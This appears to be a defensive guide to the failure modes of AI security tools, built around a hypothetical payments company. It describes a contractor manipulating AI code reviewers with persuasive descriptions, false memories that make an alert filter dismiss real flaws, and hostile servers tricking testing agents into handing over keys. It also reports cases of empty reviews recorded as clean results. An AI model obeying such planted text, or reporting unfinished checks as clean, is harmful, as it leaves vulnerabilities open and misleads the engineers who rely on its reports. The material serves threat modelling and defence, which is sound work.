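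**Expiry** limits the damage from entries that nobody notices, but how much depends on when the clock restarts. Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, and the period may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks the memory and uses it. A false memory that passes the check and is used every week could therefore last indefinitely. For anything that suppresses alerts, the payments company should count from the day a person approved it and require a new approval when the period ends.

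**Rollback** restores an earlier version of the tool, its memory or its rules. The company then has to recheck the results produced while the poisoned version was in use. If a false memory was active for three months, the filter would have dismissed about 2,600 alerts in that time. Semgrep's explanations mention the memory behind a dismissal where relevant, so the company might only have to recheck the alerts that relied on the false one. With a poisoned model, no such record shows which dismissals were affected, so the company would have to run all 2,600 alerts through a different model or have people read them.

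After a compromise like Trivy's, the company also has to replace every credential the pipeline could reach and confirm that the old ones no longer work. The attackers were able to return because Aqua's replacement of credentials on 1 March was incomplete.

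## Failures in ordinary use without an attacker

Even without an attacker, an AI security tool can report different flaws each time it scans the same code. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), an AI coding agent searched one web application for places where a user could access another user's records. Three identical runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings. The study used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which are now several generations old.

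Inconsistent results also cause errors in vulnerability-tracking software, which often marks a flaw as fixed when a new scan no longer reports it. If the payments company's scanner reports the invoice flaw on Monday and misses it on Tuesday, the tracker may close the ticket while the flaw is still there. If a third scan reports the flaw again, the tracker could open a duplicate ticket.

Snyk (2026) measured repeatability with 300 scans of ten small JavaScript applications. Five setups of Claude models and Snyk's own conventional scanner each scanned every application five times. The models reported 158 findings that matched flaws on Snyk's reference list, and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. They also reported 161 findings that weren't on the list, but only 22 of these appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in just one.

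Both companies sell conventional scanners, and Snyk's reference list came from its own scanner, so that scanner's perfect score shows only that it gives the same answers each time. A finding repeated in every model run may be right or wrong. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Snyk considers probably real. In another, all 25 reported an injection in a function that prints the command without sending it to a database.

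Independent tests found similar variation. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had six models scan four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, using five prompts and running every combination three times. The two Qwen models gave the same result in all three runs only 50% of the time, compared with 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini was consistent partly because it kept missing the same flaws. It found the known flaw in 48% of its scans, while the less consistent Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 63%.

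In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested newer models on production code whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each, and the runs found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. Of the flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found in either run, 58% appeared in both, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5. The most consistent model, the small Gemma 4 31B, reached 83% but found only 23 flaws.

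A model's output varies between runs because the model chooses it partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness, but an agent makes so many choices during a scan that two runs can still differ. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that if each of L decisions has at most a probability κ of being repeated in a second run, the two runs will match throughout with a probability of at most κ^L. With 200 decisions and κ = 0.99, that limit is about 13%.

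The paper therefore recommends taking decisions away from the model, for example by using fixed rules to select files and limiting the number of steps. This should make reports more stable, but if the rules leave out a file, every run will miss the flaws in it.

### What repeated scans add

Running a scan several times and combining the results can find more flaws than a single run. If a model has probability pᵢ of finding flaw i in one run, and the runs are independent, the expected share of flaws found in k runs is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all flaws.

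If each run has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, three runs together would find 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, of the flaws.

If the model can never find 30% of the flaws, it must find each of the others 85.7% of the time to keep the average recall at 60%. Three runs would then find 0.7 × (1 − 0.143³), or about 70% of the flaws, and further runs could not raise the total above 70%. The average recall of a single run is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

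Real models fall somewhere between them. The next table uses Galea Curmi and Wilde's results. The last column shows how many flaws two runs would have found if the runs were independent and all 265 flaws were equally easy for the model to find.

| Model | First run | Second run | Found in either run | Expected if independent and equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 160 | 187 |
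| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 130 | 169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 120 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 105 | 131 |

Every model in the table found more flaws with a second run, but the gain was smaller than the simple calculation predicts because each model tended to find the same flaws again. Even GLM-5.3, the best performer, found only 60.4% of the flaws in two runs. Another 38 flaws were each found by only one of the 24 combinations. Switching models may therefore uncover more new flaws than running the same model a third time.

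In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. The ten runs produced 243 distinct findings, but only 56 appeared in every run. Each additional run tended to add fewer new findings. On average, three runs produced 76% of the ten-run total, and five produced 86%.

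Most of those findings are unconfirmed, but the researchers knew of 21 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed in that version. A typical run reported one of them, and ten runs together reported four. The model examined only code selected by preset rules, which excluded 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities, so it could not have found those 16 unless the researchers changed the rules.

Repeated runs can still be worth the money. One GPT-5 mini run cost about $161, while one GPT-5.5 run on the same material cost about $900. Ten GPT-5 mini runs together covered at least 97% of what each of three stronger models reported in a single run. However, combining runs also accumulates false alarms. The payments company could keep only findings that appear in at least two runs, but it would then lose any real flaw reported in only one.

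### Flaws that models often miss

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own code. In one test, the models reviewed 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability. In the other, they searched the codebase as it stood just before each of 49 fixes. The models were not told which flaw to look for.

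| Model | Found when reviewing the pull request | Found when searching the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The samples are small, and only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instructions for pull requests also differed by telling the model to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm, which probably lowered recall. The study did not measure false alarms.

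In 12 of its 40 pull request reviews, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. Most of these pull requests made small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit to a parameter. Such changes often introduce authorisation flaws, which let people see or do things they shouldn't. At the payments company, one changed setting could stop the invoice page from checking who owns an invoice.

Authorisation flaws are hard to recognise because the code may look normal. A reviewer has to know who should have access and then check every route to the data. Sonnet sometimes treated an access check on a neighbouring function as if it also covered the function under review. In another case, it described a missing check as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 correctly found that the same code let anyone trigger a privileged operation.

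Some vulnerabilities arise only from a combination of changes. One pull request may add vulnerable code that is disabled, and a later one may enable it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left such cases out of the pull request test because neither change creates the vulnerability alone. Their results therefore don't show how often a reviewer that looks at one change at a time would miss such vulnerabilities.

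Race conditions, flaws in which the result depends on the order of events, pose a similar problem. If a customer sends two refund requests at the same moment, both could pass the balance check before either payment is recorded, and the company would pay twice. Every line of the code may look correct, so a reviewer can see the flaw only by considering two requests at once.

Wu and colleagues' system starts from calls to risky functions, and they acknowledge that it may have no rule for race conditions. They also compared five scanning setups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL with 64 known vulnerabilities. Together, the setups found 43 and missed 21. One of the missed flaws was the reuse of a number that must be different for every encrypted message. Finding it requires following the program across several messages.

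Models also miss familiar flaws. In three of the Airbnb cases, GPT-5.5 opened the files containing a well-known unsafe way of loading data but reported nothing. None of the six models that Neef and colleagues tested found a stored script injection in one WordPress plugin, despite 90 scans. A list of difficult categories is a useful starting point, but the payments company would also need to test its tool on ordinary flaws.

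### When related models write and review the code

Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of flaws. Adding a second, equally good reviewer reduces the share missed to 16% if their mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 40% if both always miss the same flaws.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model writes code and another from the same family reviews it, the two tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data and methods. The problem is worse when the reviewer sees only the code. If the writing model wrongly assumed that any logged-in customer may read invoices, nothing in the code contradicts that assumption. A written access rule would give the reviewer something to check the code against.

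*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. A company that buys a stronger model as a reviewer may therefore get a less independent review than it expects. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests basing the reviewing agents on different models.

A model can still find many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models reviewed 89 pieces of code they had written, all with mathematically proven flaws. They recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21.3%. The test included no safe code, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise. Most of the flaws involved numbers too large for the space reserved for them. Six conventional tools together caught only 2 of 90, so adding a scanner wouldn't have solved the problem.

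In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

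For the payments company, a different model is worth trying as a second reviewer, but only if it is good at the task. Coming from a different supplier is weak evidence that a model is capable or independent of the first model.

### Empty reports from unfinished checks

A report with no findings may mean that the tool checked the code and found nothing, or that it never finished. In Song's own experiment, 14 of 540 reviews by outside models failed, five through timeouts or crashes and nine because the output was unreadable, but all 14 were first recorded as completed reviews with no findings. Song found the error in an audit and excluded them.

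A tool can also lose findings between stages. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, each model rechecked its own findings, and the system kept only those the model confirmed. An audit of 1,350 discarded reports found that 118 had no recorded verdict. When Semgrep used Codex, 9 of 66 reports came back in an invalid format. The researchers read those reports anyway, but an automated pipeline might have treated them as empty.

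| Cause | Why findings may be missing | What the company should record |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | The flaw comes after the point where the tool stops reading | How much of each file the tool read |
| Timeout or exhausted budget | The agent stops before it reaches the flaw | Why it stopped and which files it had not examined |
| Refused request | The model declines to analyse code that looks like an attack | The refusal, as a separate result |
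| Unreadable output | The surrounding software cannot read the model's findings | The error and the original output |
| Model change | A new version overlooks flaws that the old one found | The exact model version, if the supplier provides it |

The tool in the Airbnb test cut off each file at 50,000 characters, stopped after 60 steps and left out findings with a confidence score below 0.7. Such limits are reasonable because a scan without them could become very expensive or noisy, but a developer who sees a clean report needs to know whether any of them took effect.

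Model changes are harder to notice because the tool keeps working. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used model names that did not identify a dated version, so a supplier could have updated a model without changing its name. Their results suggest how much a switch could matter, since recall on pull requests ranged from 17.5% to 52.5% across models given the same instructions.

Wu and colleagues' system tries to confirm findings by running the affected program, and they report "not exploitable" separately from "could not be tested". Of 2,933 findings in 14 projects, 808 had not yet been tested this way. Counting those as harmless would have made the scanned software look much safer than the evidence allowed.

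#### Blocking or allowing changes during an outage

When the AI reviewer is unavailable, the payments company must either hold changes until it returns or let them through. Suppose 30 routine changes arrive during a four-hour outage. If one change in 100 contains a serious flaw and the reviewer normally catches half of these, letting all 30 through would add an average of 30 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.15 serious flaws, or about one for every seven such outages.

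Blocking the changes avoids that risk, but each change waits two hours on average if they arrive evenly. One of them might be an urgent repair for a vulnerability that attackers are already using. The company could hold changes to sensitive code, let a person approve urgent repairs and allow low-risk changes through. Once the service returned, it would have to review everything it had let through.

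### Over-reliance and alert fatigue

People may check less carefully when they believe a tool has already checked. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. That study was about writing code, and the assistants it tested are now old. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) points out that developers use these tools to save time, so it is unrealistic to expect them to check every result thoroughly.

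An AI reviewer can make security worse if developers stop checking code themselves. Suppose developers find 40% of flaws on their own, and an AI reviewer finds 52.5%, like GPT-5.5 in the Airbnb test. If the developers keep checking, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's, the two together miss 28.5%. If the developers stop, the AI alone misses 47.5%, still fewer than the 60% the developers missed without it. But a reviewer that finds only 17.5%, like Opus 4.7 in the same test, would miss 82.5% on its own.

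Monperrus notes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a model may approve the change. He suggests training reviewing agents to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. This would help only if developers then looked more closely at the changes that received that answer.

Too many findings can also make people careless. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a $315 scan of 1.8 million lines of code that returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, nearly a year of one engineer's work. Contrast sells a competing approach, which monitors running applications. The scan also used a simple setup that many companies would improve before relying on it.

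AI triage of the findings helped only partly. When Claude reassessed 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different developers confirmed 14.9% and left 57% undecided. Security engineers then judged half of the remaining findings to be false.

Organisations that accept reports from outsiders can't control how many arrive. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. They had been receiving a large number of poor reports, many written with AI. A triage assistant could sort such reports faster, but it may wrongly dismiss a report of a real vulnerability.

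Genuine reports are accumulating too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, describes a case in October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a common web programming language, within six weeks. Attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. The payments company's assistant should not simply close a duplicate report, because it may mean attackers also know about the flaw.

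### Faulty fixes and rushed patches

An automatic fix can break code that worked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming puzzles. Either the same model or the other one then reviewed each solution and could rewrite it. Hidden tests checked the programs before and after the review.

| Writer and reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Working programs broken |
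|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 (2.8%) |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 (12.3%) |
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 (6.0%) |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 (7.2%) |

Whether the second pass helped depended largely on how many mistakes the first had left. Codex had left 33 faulty programs, so repairs easily outnumbered breakages. Claude had left only 10, so even a fairly low breakage rate cancelled out the repairs or made the results worse. The reviewers couldn't run tests and were working on puzzles rather than security repairs, so the rates are only a rough guide to automatic fixes in a real project, where tests would catch some of the damage.

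Some automatic fixes respond to false alarms. Semgrep saw an AI agent break code by adding a second layer of protection to text on web pages that were already safe. In another case, the agent's repair was incomplete because it did not use the project's existing access checks. A developer might accept either change because it appears to improve security.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter procedure to test fixes for 23 flaws they could trigger. The attack had to work on the original program, fail after the fix and work again once the fix was removed. The last step matters because an attack also fails if the fix breaks the whole program. All 23 fixes passed, and they usually changed about eight lines. But the procedure doesn't test the program's other functions, and only 11 of the flaws came from an independent project.

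The payments company would also need to run its ordinary tests, which takes time when attackers may already know about the flaw. If the search page is under attack, the company could turn it off while testing the fix. If the page is too important to turn off, the company could release the fix to a small share of customers first and be ready to restore the previous version. Restoring that version would bring the vulnerability back, so the company would still need another way to block the attack.

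## How to inventory tools and write threat scenarios

A threat scenario is a written account of who or what causes a failure, which input it comes through, what effect it has, and how anyone would notice. The payments company can write scenarios only for tools it knows it has, so it has to list its tools first. OWASP treats a missing inventory as a risk in its guide to scoring agent risks, because a company can't enforce controls on tools it doesn't know about.

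### Listing the tools

Asking the staff which AI tools they use will miss some, because suppliers add AI features to products that companies already own. The payments company should also check:

- the apps and workflow files that have access to its repositories
- its stored keys for model providers, and the providers' bills
- the AI settings in GitHub, the scanner and the ticket tracker
- the coding agents on developers' own computers

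The last group is easy to overlook. OWASP notes that many developers let these agents act without asking for approval, which gives an agent the developer's full permissions.

Suppose the search turns up a fifth tool, an AI option in the conventional scanner that somebody turned on during a trial. It lowers the severity of some alerts before the company's own filter receives them. It needs its own entry because nobody checks those changes. The entries for the four known tools might look like this.

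| | AI reviewer | Alert filter | Testing agent | Report assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Supplier's choice, no dated version | Dated version the company chose | Dated version the company chose | Supplier's choice, no dated version |
| Inputs | Code changes, descriptions, instruction files | Scanner alerts, code, stored memories | Responses from the staging server | Outsiders' reports, old tickets |
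| Who can write them | Developers and contractors; anyone, for the open-source library | Developers and contractors | Developers, customers whose messages the company copied, any intruder on the server | Anyone |
| Credentials | Repository token | Read access to code, write access to alerts | Two test accounts, model key | Write access to the ticket tracker |
| Actions | Comments and approves | Dismisses alerts or passes them on | Sends requests, runs commands on its own machine | Labels, ranks and closes reports |
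| Decision it influences | Whether a change merges | Which alerts a developer reads | What the company repairs before release | Which reports an engineer reads, and when |
| Owner | Head of engineering | Application security lead | Testing lead | Incident response lead |

The row on who can write the inputs usually takes the most work. It should name the widest group with access, including people who can only reach the tool indirectly. The credentials row should list everything the agent can reach, including resources nobody meant to give it access to, such as the shared cache in the Cline compromise.

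The owner should be an employee who can turn the tool off. The supplier of a bought product may be the only one who can repair it, but the company still suffers if somebody manipulates it, as OWASP points out in its AI Exchange, an online guide to AI threats.

### Finding what could go wrong

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, builds on four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. The inventory covers the first question by listing what the company has. For the second, the company can ask how someone could manipulate or poison each input, store and output, and how each could fail without an attacker. These questions give the following candidates for the alert filter.

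| | Manipulation | Poisoning | Operational failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: the code around an alert | A false comment sways the verdict | A merged instruction file sways every later verdict | The tool cuts off a long file before the flaw |
| Store: memories | Planted text gets the agent to save an instruction | A false reason for one dismissal becomes a general rule | A true memory goes out of date when a library changes |
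| Output: the verdict | Planted text makes the model play down the flaw | A tampered release removes chosen findings | The pipeline treats an unreadable answer as "no finding" |

Doing this for every tool soon produces more candidate scenarios than anyone will maintain. The company can merge those that have the same safeguard and the same sign of failure. OWASP's guide also has a decision path for skipping irrelevant threats. Its first questions are whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. If the filter stored nothing, the company could drop the middle row of the table.

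Such shortcuts can remove relevant threats. A 2024 version of the AI Exchange advised organisations with generative models to ignore evasion. That advice may suit a customer service chatbot, but for a code scanner it would exclude disguised code, one of the best-measured ways to make the tool fail. The company should write down its reason whenever it drops a candidate threat.

*The Agentic SDLC*, from the insurer GEICO, argues that whiteboard sessions, spreadsheet risk registers and human reviews of threat models are too slow for software that agents write, and that companies should keep threat modeling but automate it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that automates threat modeling. It examines code using MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the outside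 services the system connects to.

GEICO is right about the inventory, since permissions and model versions change too often to track by hand. Software can also suggest threat scenarios, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the company can accept the remaining risk. A model that drafts scenarios by reading the repository needs an inventory entry too, because an attacker can write some of what it reads.

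### The scenario template

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Cause | The person or fault that starts the failure |
| Entry point | The input, store or output from the inventory |
| Preconditions | What else must be true for the failure to happen |
| Effect | The harm to customers or the company |
| Existing safeguard | What already prevents or limits the harm |
| Sign of failure | What someone would see, and where |
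| Evidence | How well anyone has shown that this can happen |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong with the safeguard working |
| Owner | The person who must act |
| Test | A way to check the safeguard and the sign |
| Review date | A date, plus any change that should bring it forward |

The company can fill in the evidence field using a scale from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define three levels. An attack is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The company needs a fourth level, "inferred", for a scenario that follows from how a tool works but that nobody has shown. It can use the same words for operational failures,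 depending on whether they have appeared in research, a realistic trial or ordinary use.

### Four completed records

The next two records concern the dishonest contractor. One is a case of manipulation and the other of poisoning.

| Field | Code review: persuasive description | Static scanning: false memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A contractor wants to keep the search page flaw in the code | The contractor dismisses a real alert and gives a false reason |
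| Entry point | The pull request's description, commit messages and comments | The reason, which the filter can store as a memory |
| Preconditions | The contractor can revise after each rejection; the change counts as routine, so no person has to approve it | An administrator approves the memory without checking the library it describes |
| Effect | The flaw merges, and outsiders can read customers' records | The filter dismisses real alerts about other people's code |
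| Existing safeguard | The conventional scanner still raises an alert | The administrator's approval |
| Sign of failure | Several rejections, then an approval after only the text has changed | A jump in dismissals that cite one memory |
| Evidence | Demonstrated: refined descriptions got 32 of 33 known flaws past two commercial reviewers, though newer reviewers resist better | Inferred: researchers have planted instructions in other agents' memories |
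| Remaining risk | The contractor disguises the code itself | A true memory becomes false when the library changes |
| Owner | Head of engineering | Application security lead |
| Test | Submit a planted flaw with a plain description, then with a persuasive one | Check whether each proposed memory would hide a known flaw |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or when the model changes | 1 February 2027, or when the library changes |

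The two records together show that the same contractor could combine the attacks. The scanner's alert is the safeguard against the persuasive description, but it goes to the filter, and the false memory could lead the filter to dismiss it. The company should use the inventory to check whether each safeguard depends on another AI tool, and whether the same person can influence both tools. Here, the company could send alerts about database commands straight to a developer.

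The other two records involve a hostile staging server and a failure with no attacker.

| Field | Dynamic testing: hostile server | Triage: report closed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An intruder controls the staging server | The assistant matches a genuine report to an old ticket |
| Entry point | Any response the agent reads | The outsider's report and the ticket history |
| Preconditions | The agent's machine holds a model key, and the agent does what the response tells it to | One scan missed the invoice flaw, so the tracker marked it as fixed; the assistant can close duplicates |
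| Effect | The intruder gets the key, and the agent never tests the search page | Customers can still read each other's invoices, and the reporter may publish the flaw |
| Existing safeguard | Test accounts with no access to real payments | The reporter can reply |
| Sign of failure | Someone uses a worthless decoy key left on the agent's machine; the log shows pages the agent never opened | A new report arrives about a ticket marked as fixed |
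| Evidence | Feasible: agents gave up a key in 9 of 48 runs against the AgentTrap decoy | Inferred as a whole, though scans of the same code do return different findings |
| Remaining risk | The intruder feeds the agent false results without stealing anything | The assistant ranks a new, genuine report too low |
| Owner | Testing lead | Incident response lead |
| Test | Run the agent against a clean copy with a decoy page and a decoy key | Resubmit reports of known flaws after closing their tickets |
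| Review date | 1 April 2027, or when the agent gets a new tool | 1 April 2027, or when the tracker's rules change |

The weakest entry here is the reporter's ability to reply, because it depends on an outsider caring enough to argue with an automated message. A better safeguard would be to stop the assistant from closing a report that matches a ticket marked as fixed, since such a report suggests that the fix failed.

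### When advice becomes a gate

A person currently has to approve every change to the payment code, so the AI reviewer's verdict on those changes is only advice. One scenario covers any wrong answer, because the same person weighs both missing warnings and false alarms. If the company drops the approval requirement to save time, the AI reviewer's verdict becomes decisive. A wrong approval and a wrong rejection then have different effects and need separate records.

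| | Advice: wrong answer | Gate: wrong approval | Gate: wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | A person may miss a flaw or waste time on a false alarm | A flaw reaches customers without anyone reading the code | An urgent repair waits while attackers use the flaw |
| Safeguard | The person's own reading | A separate check that doesn't rely on the reviewer | A named engineer who can override the gate |
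| Sign of failure | The person disagrees with the comment | Possibly none until someone exploits the flaw | The developer complains within minutes |
| Owner | The person who approves the change | Head of engineering | Engineer on call |

The safeguards also conflict. An easy override gets the repair out sooner but gives the contractor another way past the gate. The company could let the on-call engineer override a rejection, provided that a second person reads the change the same day.

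A useful question for spotting this kind of change, from OWASP's scoring guide, is whether the agent can commit actions without a human co-signing them. Whenever the answer changes, the company should rewrite the records for that tool, even if only one setting changed and the model is the same.

### What the published frameworks supply

A company can start from the lists of AI threats and controls that several organisations publish. Most of these lists concentrate on what an attacker does or on harmful actions an agent takes. A security tool can do as much damage by failing to report a problem, and only the company knows who assumes nothing is wrong when the tool reports nothing.

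#### OWASP's verification standard

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is most useful for the safeguard and test fields. OWASP lists version 1.0 as the latest stable release, with 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. It assigns each requirement to one of three levels and advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the requirements for agents include limits on how much an agent can run, human approval for high-impact actions, isolated tools and a way to shut the agent down. The standard doesn't include a method for assessing risk, so the company can't use it to determine which scenario matters most.

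Older descriptions can mislead. In advertising a June 2026 conference talk, OWASP (2026) still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. Companies should therefore cite a requirement with its version, as OWASP recommends. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 requires an agent's identity credentials to change on a defined schedule.

OWASP's *付録 C* is a Japanese edition of the standard's Appendix C, on AI-assisted coding, with the newer requirements left in English. It requires a threat model of each AI coding tool and a new evaluation after each major version change. The threat model must cover misuse, data leaks, dependencies and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The list omits missed vulnerabilities, which are the main danger for a security reviewer. The wording may differ in version 1.0, so the company should check it before citing a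 requirement.

Another requirement in the appendix bars autonomous agents from approving, merging, signing or deploying their own work. Its literal wording lets one agent approve another's code, even if both use the same model and make the same mistakes. The appendix partly closes that gap by requiring human review of all AI-generated code. Neither rule covers the contractor, who writes the code by hand and needs only the AI reviewer's approval.

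#### OWASP's threat guide and Top 10 lists

OWASP's agentic threat guide, version 1.1 from December 2025, describes 17 threats and mitigations for each. It is the best source of ideas for the table of inputs, stores and outputs. In one example, which is close to the false memory record, an attacker gradually teaches an AI security system to treat malicious activity as normal. But none of the 17 threats covers a scan that times out on its own and looks like a clean result. The guide refers to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is no longer current.

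OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of that Top 10 in September. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He also says that expert opinion and the data matched most clearly on "Excessive Agency", the risk of giving a model more power to act than is safe, which is now in third place. That supports starting with the tools that can do the most.

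OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, though people often label it 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) gives controls and signs to watch for under each risk, which can help with two of the harder fields in a record. A Top 10 is a good check for missing scenarios, but a risk that ranks low across all AI applications may still be the most serious one for a code scanner.

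#### MITRE ATLAS and NIST

ATLAS gives standard names to attacks and collects real cases, so it helps with the cause and evidence fields. Version 5.0.0, from October 2025, added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration, which match the false memory and the hostile instruction file. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports more agent techniques in version 5.4.0, from February 2026. In May, Cunningham (2026) announced further techniques and case studies, and a filter for strength of evidence. Because the catalogue changes quickly, each record should give the ATLAS version used. ATLAS covers what attackers do, so it offers little help with operational failures.

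The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. These categories make a good checklist for preconditions. NIST published a 2025 edition, although OWASP's scoring guide still cites the 2023 edition. The taxonomy describes attacks in general, so the company has to work out which of its tools they could reach.

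NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, which NIST released in August 2025, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a standard baseline. The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST released an outline for discussion, but it was for predictive AI, such as fraud detectors. Neither document is a finished set of controls for a company's security agents.

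### Scoring the scenarios

A company with dozens of records has to decide which to deal with first. One common engineering method rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three numbers. Suppose the false memory gets 8, 3 and 9, while reviews that time out get 6 for everything:

- False memory: 8 × 3 × 9 = 216
- Timed-out reviews: 6 × 6 × 6 = 216

The scores are equal, but the false memory is rare, serious and almost invisible, so the company most needs a way to detect it. The timeouts happen fairly often and do moderate harm, so for those the company may do better to make the service more reliable.

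Even the tie depends on where the scale starts. If the ratings ran from 0 to 9, the same judgements would give 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 for the false memory and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 for the timeouts, so the timeouts would come first. The product has no fixed meaning because the ratings only put risks in order, and an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Multiplying the ratings can also lead a team to the wrong repair. Lowering the false memory's likelihood by one point cuts its score from 216 to 144, while making the false memory one point easier to detect cuts the score only to 192. A team that wants a lower score would work on likelihood, the rating it knows least about.

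Likelihood is especially hard to judge when an attacker can choose the weakest point. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk attackers. They differed in orchestration, or how they coordinated the work. The need for expert skill is therefore a weak reason to rate an attack as unlikely. The access an attacker needs is a better guide, and the inventory already records it.

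#### How OWASP's AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) avoids simple multiplication of ratings. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reports. It starts with a score from CVSS 4.0, the standard 0 to 10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

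AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

- **B** is the CVSS score.
- **F** is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. Each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **T** is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- **M** is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

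In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent uses as its memory. The CVSS score is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and a demonstration exists. The agent's abilities therefore add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1 points. With no mitigation, the final score is 8.9, which OWASP rates High.

The score's breakdown can help show which fix to choose. In another example, someone slowly shifts an assistant's goals. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that most of the risk comes from how the organisation uses the agent, so restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

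#### For and against a single score

A single score lets different teams sort a long list the same way, and it forces them to write down their assumptions. It also fits into the risk registers and release checks that large companies already have. If a company has hundreds of findings, ranking them imperfectly is better than fixing whichever ones a manager pushes hardest for.

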